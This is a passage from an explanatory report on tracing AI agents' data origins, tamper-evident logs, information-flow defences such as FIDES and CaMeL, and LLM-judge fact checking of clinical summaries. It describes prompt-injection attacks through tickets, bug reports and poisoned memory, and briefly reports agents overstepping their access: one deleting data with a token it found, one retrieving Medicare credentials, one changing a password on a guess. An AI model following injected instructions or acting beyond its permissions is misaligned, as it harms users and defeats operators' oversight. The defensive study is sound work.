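The printer agent's earlier decisions are part of its input, and PROV-AGENT links each one to the step that produced it. The origin of data is harder to trace when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Suppose the maintenance agent read the old manual in March and stored the note "P-12: maximum 16 bar". When a technician asks about the pump in June, the agent finds the note and answers without opening a manual. A complete trace of the June run contains the note, but only the March trace contains the manual. Without a link between the two traces, an auditor cannot tell whether the figure came from a document, a user or the model.

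The link has to exist as soon as the agent writes the note. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory item with its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it, the operation that produced it, a confidence level and a history of changes. The operation matters because agents rarely copy a source word for word. They summarise documents, merge observations and guess at users' preferences. Reflexion, one of the systems in the survey, stores comments on its own failures. These comments are the model's conclusions about events, and a later run should not treat them as observations.

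With these links in place, when a new manual replaces an old one, the plant could find every note derived from the old manual and every answer and action that relied on those notes. The links would also help after an attack. Untrusted web pages and documents can introduce false items into an agent's memory, where they may go unnoticed until a later task retrieves them. If each item is linked to its source, the operator can remove everything that came from the same page.

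All seven memory systems that Wang and colleagues compare have some way to record how items enter memory and how the agent retrieves them. None fully handles conflicts between items or checks an item against its evidence. Some security tools do better on these points, but they track how an agent uses an item during one run, not its history across sessions. Recording that history is also not enough if the model never receives it, as happened with the revoked policies in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

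### How a hash chain makes a log tamper-evident

These records are only as trustworthy as the party that keeps them. An operator who fears blame could delete a line from an ordinary log or change a file name. Wang and colleagues call protection against such changes "assurance", and an ordinary log has none. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them. An attested log adds a proof, such as a digital signature, that lets an outsider confirm which system produced the log.

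A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, or fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each record also covers the fingerprint before it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the records, *H* is the hash function and the symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data, the fingerprints are:

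*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *r*₃)

The table shows a run in which the maintenance agent used the wrong manual. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Input to the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search returned the old and new manuals | Record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent opened the old manual | 7c1e and record 2 | a94b |
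| 3 | The agent answered "16 bar" | a94b and record 3 | 03fd |

At the end of the run, the plant sends the last fingerprint, 03fd, to an outside auditor. Later, someone changes record 2 to "The agent opened the new manual". When the auditor recalculates the chain, record 2 no longer gives a94b, so record 3 no longer gives 03fd. Removing record 2 or swapping two records would also change the last fingerprint.

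The auditor needs the outside copy because anyone who controls the whole log can change record 2 and recalculate every later fingerprint, which produces a new, consistent chain. They can also remove record 3 and leave a shorter, consistent chain. The auditor can detect both changes because neither chain ends in 03fd, but can't detect changes made before the fingerprint was sent.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the agent opened a third document with a tool that nobody had set up for recording, the chain would still be valid. The best chance of finding the gap is to compare the log with one that someone else keeps, such as the document store's access log.

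The chain preserves false inputs. If a faulty sensor reports 200 degrees instead of 900, the chain protects the record of 200 degrees. The chain also does not establish that the agent used what it read. Record 2 proves, at most, that the agent opened the old manual, because the figure of 16 bar might have come from the model's training data. Wang and colleagues similarly note that an attested log can preserve a judge's mistaken finding that a source supports a claim.

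In the Medicare case, a chain would have let Services Australia check that any records it received had not changed since OpenAI's first email, if that email had included a fingerprint of the trace. Someone would still have had to read the records to learn that the agent had retrieved credentials.

### How often agent traces have this protection

Wang and colleagues compared representative agent, memory, safety and monitoring systems, and none of the descriptions establishes that the traces are tamper-evident or attested. Souza and colleagues don't report any such protection for PROV-AGENT either. Traces without it may be adequate for a developer debugging their own system, but the lack of protection is a weakness when a customer or regulator has to rely on records that the operator could have edited.

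The finding covers only what the publications mention. A company might store its traces in a database that prevents changes without describing this in a research paper, and a survey of papers would count that system as unprotected. Wang and colleagues also found their 71 works through citations rather than a keyword search. They started with fifteen works and followed citations in both directions until they found no more that met their criteria. The starting works cover provenance, information security, citations, tool use, memory, monitoring and debugging, but none is specifically about secure logging, so the search may have missed relevant systems in that field.

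Wang and colleagues screened and rated the works without an independent second rater. Of the 71 works, 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and 3 are standards or specifications. The preprints are concentrated in monitoring, enforcement and data-flow tracking, and the authors advise more caution about their conclusions in these areas. The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely report protected traces, but it does not estimate how many agents in commercial use have them.

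### The costs of storage and privacy

Wang and colleagues list storage among the overheads of detailed provenance but give no figures. A log that stores the full input of every model call can grow quickly, because an agent's model receives the whole history of the run at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (short units of text), the history contains 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, while the log contains about 5 million. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids the repetition, but an investigator then has to reassemble the input.

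OpenTelemetry's designers faced a similar choice. Greptime reports that an earlier version recorded each message as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that users found them hard to search and connect. The newer version keeps the messages from each model call together.

PROV-AGENT can store a pointer to a large data file instead of the file itself. This saves space, but the pointer leads to what the agent read only if nobody has moved or changed the file. A fingerprint of the file in the log lets an auditor check that the file still matches what the agent received, but it cannot restore the original if someone has replaced it. A plant that relies on pointers therefore has to keep its superseded manuals in an archive that the agent's ordinary searches don't reach.

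Operators can also save space by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is common in software monitoring. A sample is enough to measure average speed but not to investigate rare events. If OpenAI had kept a random 1% of its runs, it would have had a 99% chance of losing the record of the Medicare access.

Privacy limits what operators can reasonably keep. The OpenTelemetry conventions warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. A trace can also contain passwords and access tokens. The coding agent at PocketOS found its token in a file, so a full record of that run would probably have included it. Anyone who could read the log, including another agent, could then have used the token. An operator can reduce this risk by removing credentials before storage, restricting access to the traces and deleting them after a fixed period.

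Deleting records conflicts with making them tamper-evident, because an auditor cannot recalculate a fingerprint from a record that no longer exists. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the structure of a trace, meaning its items, links and order. An auditor could then detect missing or rearranged records without seeing their content, but could not detect a change within a record, such as from "16 bar" to "12 bar". An alternative is to build the chain from fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can then delete a sensitive document and keep its fingerprint, and the rest of the chain remains valid, but the auditor can no longer read what the agent read. For short or predictable content, such as a pressure in whole bars, the operator must also add a random value before calculating the fingerprint, or anyone could recover the content by trying all the possibilities.

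The right level of detail depends on what the agent can do. For low-risk uses, Wang and colleagues consider it enough to link the claims in an answer to their sources afterwards. For tools with serious effects, they recommend tracking the origin of each argument passed to the tool while the agent runs. At the plant, a technician who reads "12 bar" on a screen needs to know which manual it came from. If the agent sets the limit in the pump's controller, the system needs to trace the number before writing it. Integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, can then stay attached to the number on its way to the controller, so that a program can block the change.

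## Limiting which data can trigger an action: FIDES and CaMeL

Using integrity labels to block actions is a form of information-flow control, a method from computer security. Two designs apply it to AI agents: FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

The main purpose of FIDES and CaMeL is to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in a document, email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A model receives all its input as one stream of text, so it has no reliable way to tell an outsider's instructions from its user's. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but this lowers the risk without removing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which attackers defeated a combination of two defences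 of this kind 100% of the time. Information-flow control doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

### Denning's rule for combining labels

The method goes back to 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In her model every item of data belongs to a security class, and a rule determines which classes information may flow between. If a program computes a result from several items, an operator written ⊕ combines their classes:

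class of *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ

The program may store the result in a file only if the rule permits a flow from this combined class to the file's class.

The combined class has to be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. Otherwise, Denning explains, a program that may store *a* + *b* in a file but may not store *a* there could set *b* to zero and store the sum, which would then equal *a*. The combined class should also be no more restrictive than this requires. A lattice is an ordered set of classes in which any two classes have such a combination and a corresponding lower bound. In one of Denning's examples, a report that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may go only into files approved for both.

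Denning's examples concern secrecy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that presents FIDES, apply the same rule to integrity with two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). They write the operator as ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input. FIDES also uses secrecy labels, which can list who may read an item. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

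### A runbook and an outside ticket

Suppose the chemical plant has a runbook, an approved written procedure, for pump controller faults. Under the runbook, staff restart a controller that has stopped responding. A restart halts the pump for several minutes, so the plant treats it as a consequential action. An outside contractor reports faults through a ticket system, and a technician asks the maintenance agent to handle the open ticket for P-12.

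The plant labels the technician's request and the runbook as trusted. It labels the ticket as untrusted because people outside the plant can write it. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has received so far, takes the combined label of its contents.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The technician asks the agent to handle the ticket | Trusted | Trusted |
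| The agent reads the runbook | Trusted | Trusted |
| The agent reads the ticket | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent requests a restart | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The plant's policy permits a restart only from a trusted context, so a program outside the model blocks the request, whatever the ticket contains. With only this basic form of label tracking, a hidden instruction in a contractor's ticket could not cause the agent to raise the pump's pressure limit, but an honest ticket about a real fault could not lead to a restart either.

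### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES is designed to let an agent use untrusted text without that text reaching the model that decides what to do. Costa and colleagues use the term "planner" for the component that chooses the next step.

Tools attach labels to the data they return, down to individual fields if necessary. For example, the plant's own system assigns the ticket number, so this field can be trusted even though the fault description cannot. Before FIDES passes a result to the planner's model, it compares each field's label with that of the context. If a field would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores its content in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use this name in a tool call, and FIDES inserts the content when it makes the call. The agent can therefore forward the ticket to the plant's electricians without reading it. The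 decision to send the message and the choice of recipients remain trusted, while the message text is labelled untrusted.

Forwarding is not enough if the agent has to decide whether the runbook applies. FIDES therefore lets the planner send a question about the variable to a second, quarantined language model that has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison described this idea in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A hidden instruction may still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text, which FIDES stores in another variable, again with an untrusted label. *SPA* (2026), a later design, follows the same rule and treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted. Without this rule, an attacker could get an instruction past the check by having a model rephrase it.

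If the planner opened a variable containing free text, the whole context would become untrusted. Costa and colleagues avoid this by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. The planner can ask for a yes or no, or for a choice from a fixed list, and the software prevents the model from generating anything else. The label records the answer's type and origin. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries at most three, but free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but reject one based on untrusted free text.

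At the plant, the planner would ask whether the ticket reports that the controller has stopped responding. If the answer is yes, it requests a restart of P-12, the pump identified in the technician's request. Whoever wrote the ticket can influence only whether the restart happens. If the planner also needed the ticket to identify the faulty pump, it could limit the answer to the plant's list of pumps, but an attacker could then choose which pump on the list to restart.

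The last step is the policy check, which is ordinary code and always gives the same decision for the same labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies: a consequential action may proceed only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and a message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its content. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can look for another way to do the task.

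These checks do not stop every leak. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies or transforms data, from implicit flows, in which data determine whether a program does something. If an agent emails the payroll office only when a secret report mentions redundancies, the office can infer something about the report from the email's arrival, whatever the email contains. FIDES controls explicit flows of secret data but not implicit ones. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking both would be too restrictive, because an agent could hardly use a tool with visible effects after reading anything secret.

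### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Like FIDES, CaMeL puts untrusted results into variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. Its planner writes the plan as code. The interpreter that runs this code attaches tags called capabilities to the values it handles and checks them against policies before tool calls. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on results that tools return during the run, while the planner in FIDES can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

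In the runbook example, CaMeL would protect strongly against the ticket's author, who could not add a step to a plan that already exists. But the agent also looks up the runbook during the run, so the plan could follow it only if the technician included its steps in the request or an engineer built them into the agent's instructions. This suits procedures known in advance better than fault-finding, where the next step often depends on the last reading.

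### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The usual test for such designs is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems introduced with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its software determines success by checking the state of the simulated system at the end of a run, so the scores do not depend on an LLM judge.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using only the attack type that the benchmark's public ranking listed as most effective against that model. After they corrected the scores by hand, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy check switched off, and never against FIDES with the check on. Hiding untrusted text thus prevented most attacks, but the planner sometimes opened a variable it should have left closed, and only the policy check prevented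 harm in those cases.

AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on the complete system. Costa and colleagues dismissed cases in which AgentDojo counted a call that FIDES had blocked, cases in which the policy allowed the action, and cases in which the attack changed only the text of an answer. In the last kind, for example, an injected sentence makes the agent praise a particular hotel. FIDES does not try to prevent this, but it keeps the untrusted label on the text so that an interface can display a warning. At the plant, a technician who followed a manipulated recommendation would carry out the attacker's action manually.

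The researchers also used their knowledge of the attacks to choose the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zero result is therefore mainly evidence that the software enforces its policies correctly. A company has no list of future attacks, and if it labels a field as trusted by mistake, FIDES will let instructions in that field through.

The protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The table gives the percentages for OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, without attacks.

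| Environment | Basic agent, no policy check | Basic agent with policy check | FIDES with policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Messaging | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES's task completion rate was about 16 percentage points higher than a basic agent's under the same policies, which is the comparison Costa and colleagues emphasise. It was about 23 points lower than an unprotected agent's. With the check switched off, that gap shrank to about 6 points, so most of the loss came from blocked actions and not from the planner's difficulty with variables.

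Many of these blocks were intentional. Costa and colleagues examined the failures with GPT-4o and found that many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. AgentDojo's attacks use such files, so the files carried an untrusted label. An organisation that controls who may edit its runbooks could label them as trusted and avoid these failures.

Some tasks succeeded for a bad reason. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, and the planner never queried them. It guessed that a payment was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. All the labels were correct, and the policy allowed the change because the amounts were trusted data. AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

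FIDES is harder to compare directly with CaMeL. Kolluri and colleagues consider the two similar in scope and guarantees, but ran only FIDES in their experiments. They report that designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. According to Wang and colleagues, the CaMeL paper had passed peer review when they compiled their survey, but the FIDES paper had not.

### Human approvals and cost

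Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that these comparisons are unfair to protected agents. In practice, companies rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions on its own. Microsoft's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. A protected agent needs approval only when a call fails the policy check. The researchers therefore also measured how many tasks an agent completes without approval, and how many approvals it needs across all completed tasks.

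They also built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia, which uses the same labels and checks but informs the planner about the policies. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and which calls it intends to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the content, and the user's endorsement changes the label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions.

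The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five repetitions, were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With no approvals, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the basic agent did with a person approving every consequential action. The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o and no approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.3%.

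Prudentia also costs more to run. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that a banking task using GPT-4o cost an average of 0.4 US cents for a basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Office tasks cost an average of 1.0, 1.7 and 3.9 cents respectively. Much of the increase comes from longer instructions and additional steps, which the researchers had not tried to reduce. A few cents is little compared with the cost of a technician's time, but the additional steps also slow the agent down.

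The researchers assume that a person would approve every legitimate request when they count approvals, and that a person would reject every malicious one when they claim that no attack succeeds. They acknowledge that people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading, so fewer requests may also lead to better decisions. Endorsement makes each decision more consequential, because if a user endorses a long email without noticing an instruction near the end, the agent can act on that instruction without further checks.

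### Microsoft's experimental release

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. A bug report from the public contains a hidden request to publish a confidential file. The agent may follow the request and read the file, but the file's content is labelled private. When the agent then tries to post a public comment, the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

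Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes related prototypes. The GitHub server that gives agents access to GitHub data can now label the results it returns, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can check those labels. The Copilot feature is also experimental and does not yet cover all of the server's tools or other companies' servers. Microsoft has published no figures on how often these versions block attacks or legitimate work in practice.

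### False and outdated data with a trusted label

A label records where data came from, but does not show that the data are true. Suppose the contractor's ticket wrongly reports that the controller of P-12 has stopped responding. The quarantined model correctly answers "yes" to the planner's question, and the agent restarts a working pump. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to be enough for a prompt injection, which is reasonable because one bit cannot contain an instruction, but it can still start or stop a machine. The agent would do better to query the controller's status directly, because the controller is the authoritative source on whether it is responding.

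Trusted sources can also be wrong. The plant's old manual for P-12 came from its own engineering department, so a rule based on origin would label the manual's figure of 16 bar as trusted and let it reach the controller. The revoked policies in Shen and colleagues' experiment would have passed for the same reason. To catch such errors, the plant would have to label documents by whether they are in force as well as by who wrote them.

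FIDES would probably not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS either. The agent appears to have worked with the company's own files, so FIDES would have treated its context as trusted when it sent the request. The agent at the Medicare portal was reading outside data, but an operator might well have classed requests to the portal's public reporting interface as harmless.

The designers do not claim to cover these cases. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only outside data. They note that models make mistakes even when all the data are trusted. Kolluri and colleagues write that information-flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general. A plant that introduced FIDES and removed all approvals would lose the step where a person might notice an outdated pressure limit.

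Labelling data by origin is riskier when a trusted store contains text from outsiders. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted and everything from a public one as untrusted. If an employee copies a paragraph from a public website into a file in a private repository, the agent receives the paragraph with a trusted label. Preventing this would require the paragraph to keep an untrusted label when it is copied.

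### Labels that spread too far

Because any untrusted input makes the result untrusted, labels tend to spread. In Microsoft's release, once an agent has read an untrusted bug report directly, the rest of the run remains untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every item has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper also notes that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside instructions, such as a supplier's technical documentation. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties, so it tests whether a defence can permit them.

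*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature on documentation could justify a less restrictive label. For the plant, this would mean accepting instructions signed by the pump's manufacturer. The signature would show who wrote the instructions and that nobody had altered them since, but it would not show that they applied to a pump with a weaker seal.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) tests such a method, which removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, and significantly more than six of them. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attacks succeeded. If those attacks were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The method kept the relevant labels for almost all attacks. Denning's rule never drops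 an input's label, so a system that replaces this rule with an estimate gives up part of the guarantee so that the agent can do more work.

### Who assigns the labels and writes the policies

For each tool on a new server, Microsoft's labelling software needs a description of the tool's output, a function that labels its results, and a policy. Developers can choose a built-in policy or derive simple rules from existing information about the tool, such as whether it only reads data. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring some labels automatically, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They acknowledge that this may be inaccurate because someone may have shared the email more widely.

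Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of how Agent Framework treats a tool without a label. Its May 2026 announcement warns that the framework treats such a tool as trusted, but the product documentation says the tool's output is untrusted by default. An operator who relied on the wrong account could leave an outside data source unprotected, so it is worth testing the installed version with an unlabelled tool. The software also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so an operator can compare the labels with what the agent does before enforcing a policy.

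Small differences between policies can change what they guarantee. In the AgentDojo tests, the rule for sending money checked whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context but ignored the labels of the amount and the account number. If a user asked such an agent to pay an invoice, the agent could pass on both values from the invoice without reading it, so the rule would allow the payment even if the invoice was forged. A stricter rule that also required a trusted account number would block every payment that took this number from an invoice. To pay its suppliers under that rule, a company would have to keep its own verified list of their account numbers for the agent to use.

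## Checking answers against an authoritative record: VeriFact and patient files

A program can compare an account number with a verified list digit by digit. But most of what AI agents write is prose, where one fact can be worded in many ways and one sentence can combine several documents, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge to compare the text with its source. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks hospital summaries this way, using the patient's own health record as the authoritative source. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared the system's verdicts with those of clinicians on more than 13,000 statements.

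### How VeriFact checks a summary

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor summarises the stay using notes by nurses, physicians and radiologists. A language model can draft this summary, but the draft may contain a false detail among many correct ones. VeriFact looks for such details in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as short statements, each with one subject, one relation and one object. Chung and colleagues call these atomic claims.
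2. The model splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way. VeriFact stores the resulting facts with the type of note, the author's role and the date.
3. For each claim, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 facts. In the best configurations it searches for both similar meaning and shared words, and a further model then reads the claim alongside each candidate fact and ranks the candidates again.
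4. An LLM judge reads the claim and the retrieved facts, chooses a verdict and writes a reason for it.

The verdict is "supported" if the facts confirm the whole claim, "not supported" if they contradict it or confirm only part of it, and "not addressed" if they do not mention it. A doctor would normally correct a contradicted claim, but a claim that the record does not mention may be invented, or it may be new information that the doctor wants to add.

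One summary was about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact split it into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported, including a history of chronic lung disease that a physician's note also mentioned. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, so VeriFact marked the summary's claim as not supported. It marked a claim about vomiting as not addressed.

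The judge is given only the retrieved facts, so "not addressed" can also mean that the search missed the relevant note. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting they varied. When they retrieved more facts, most of the verdicts that changed moved towards the clinicians' verdicts. Accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed.

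The same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024, wrote the summaries, split the text and judged the claims. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but if it misinterprets a medical abbreviation while writing a summary, it may make the same mistake when judging the claims.

### How far clinicians agreed with one another

The researchers took the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used a doctor's original summary and a new one written by the language model. They split both kinds of summary into sentences and into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement against the patient's notes. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority verdict became the reference answer.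 If all three clinicians disagreed, two more judged the statement, and a group discussion settled any remaining cases.

The table shows how often the clinicians agreed with one another and how often VeriFact, in its best configuration, agreed with the reference answer.

| Summary written by | Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
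| Language model | Atomic claim | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Language model | Sentence | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor | Atomic claim | 73.3% | 79.2%, with the negative verdicts merged |
| Doctor | Sentence | 66.6% | 78.5%, with the negative verdicts merged |

The clinicians mostly agreed on which claims the record supported, but disagreed far more about the rest. Agreement was only 34.0% for the atomic claims in the model's summaries that at least one clinician marked as not supported. This figure is low partly because it leaves out every claim that all three clinicians accepted. Even so, a hospital cannot expect a second reader to confirm most of the errors that a first reader reports.

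The peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), it reports agreement of up to 93.2% for VeriFact and up to 88.5% between clinicians. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements, along with verdicts from newer judges, including models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

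### Whether VeriFact outperforms a clinician

In their preprint, Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks such text better than the average clinician. They base this on the difference between 92.7% and 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second for atomic claims. On atomic claims alone, VeriFact leads by only 0.3 percentage points.

The two columns also measure different things. The clinicians' figure compares one person with another, and both can make mistakes. VeriFact's figure compares the system with a majority verdict, which removes many individual mistakes. Suppose there were only two possible verdicts and each clinician independently chose the correct one 94% of the time. Two clinicians would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

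0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887

Clinicians who agree with one another 88.5% of the time could therefore each be right about 94% of the time, better than VeriFact's 88.8% on the same claims. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, roughly equal to VeriFact's result. These estimates are approximate because the study used three verdicts and clinicians may misread the same difficult notes. A fairer test would compare each clinician, like VeriFact, with a majority verdict from other clinicians. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence suggests that VeriFact performs about as well as a clinician on this task and takes far less working time.

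### Where VeriFact erred

VeriFact was good at recognising supported claims but often confused the two negative verdicts, tending to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". In the bile-duct example, it marked a history of heart-muscle disease as not supported, although its explanation was that the retrieved facts did not mention the disease. By the study's definitions, this should have been "not addressed". Merging the two verdicts raised agreement on the doctors' summaries by 10–15%, but a hospital that merges them can no longer separate likely errors from new information.

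VeriFact agreed less with clinicians on the doctors' summaries because the doctors knew more than the database contains. MIMIC-III lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient visits, and no database records every bedside conversation. Chung and colleagues expect a similar fall in accuracy if a doctor adds facts from outside the record to a model's draft. VeriFact would then flag true statements, and doctors who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

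High agreement on the model's summaries is also easier to achieve than it looks. Most claims in the summaries were supported, since the model wrote them from the same notes that VeriFact searched. A program that marked every claim as supported would score well on this text without finding any errors. It matters more to a hospital how many unsupported claims VeriFact catches and how many of its warnings are justified.

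### Claims that change meaning when split

Splitting a text into atomic claims makes it easier to check because a sentence can contain both a true and a false claim, but the judge can give it only one verdict. Doctors' notes also contain fragments, instructions and questions, which are neither true nor false. When Chung and colleagues split the doctors' summaries into sentences, 19.8% were unusable for reasons like these, compared with 0.4% when a language model rewrote the text as atomic claims.

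Rewriting can introduce errors, however. According to one summary, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram, CT scans and a heart ultrasound had shown no acute heart or lung problem, no infection of the heart's lining and no infection around the eyes. Four tests and three findings make 12 possible pairs, and the sentence does not specify which test went with which finding. The language model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which is meaningless because a heart ultrasound cannot examine the eyes. The original sentence was reasonable, so a verdict on this claim cannot be used to judge the summary's quality.

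Splitting text into claims can also drop a condition. Suppose a summary correctly states that the patient can stop taking antibiotics if Friday's scan is clear. If the splitting step produces "The patient can stop taking antibiotics", the judge may reject the summary. If the summary instead omits a condition that is in the record, a careless split of the record could remove the condition there too and hide the error.

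Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built *FactEHR*, a dataset for testing how well language models split clinical notes into claims, and found substantial differences between models. These differences affect the final percentage, because a model that extracts fewer claims leaves more of the text unchecked, and one that divides simple facts into many small claims makes a single serious error count for less. Two percentages are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

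### SourceCheckup and cited web pages

VeriFact relies on the hospital to choose the record, but a chatbot answering a medical question usually chooses its own sources. SourceCheckup, another Stanford system, tests whether the web pages a chatbot cites support its answer. It generates questions like those people ask in medical forums, collects the chatbots' answers and splits each one into statements. An LLM judge then compares every statement with the cited pages.

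In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) first applied the method to five models and 1,200 questions. Their judge, GPT-4, agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that the doctors agreed with one another less often. This comparison has the same weakness as VeriFact's, because it compares a system's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between individuals.

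The peer-reviewed study *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 model, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

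Statements in the unsupported 30% may still be true, because a model can state a correct dose and cite a page that does not mention it. The reader then has to find another source to confirm the dose. SourceCheckup can also accept a false statement if the cited page contains the same mistake.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) addresses the second problem by also rating the cited sources. It splits the answers of chat assistants, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, into small units and records whether each unit is supported by a credible source, a non-credible source or no source. An assistant that repeats an unreliable website would score well on support alone but badly on this measure. This is still a weaker standard than checking against an authoritative record, because a source can be credible in general without being the authority on a particular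 fact.

### FACTS Grounding and supplied documents

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (January 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google. Each task consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document, so the model does not choose its source. The topics include finance, medicine and law. A whole answer fails if it contains even one substantive claim that the document does not support.

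A model could pass such a test with an answer that contains almost no information, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell. The benchmark therefore uses LLM judges to disqualify answers that do not properly address the request.

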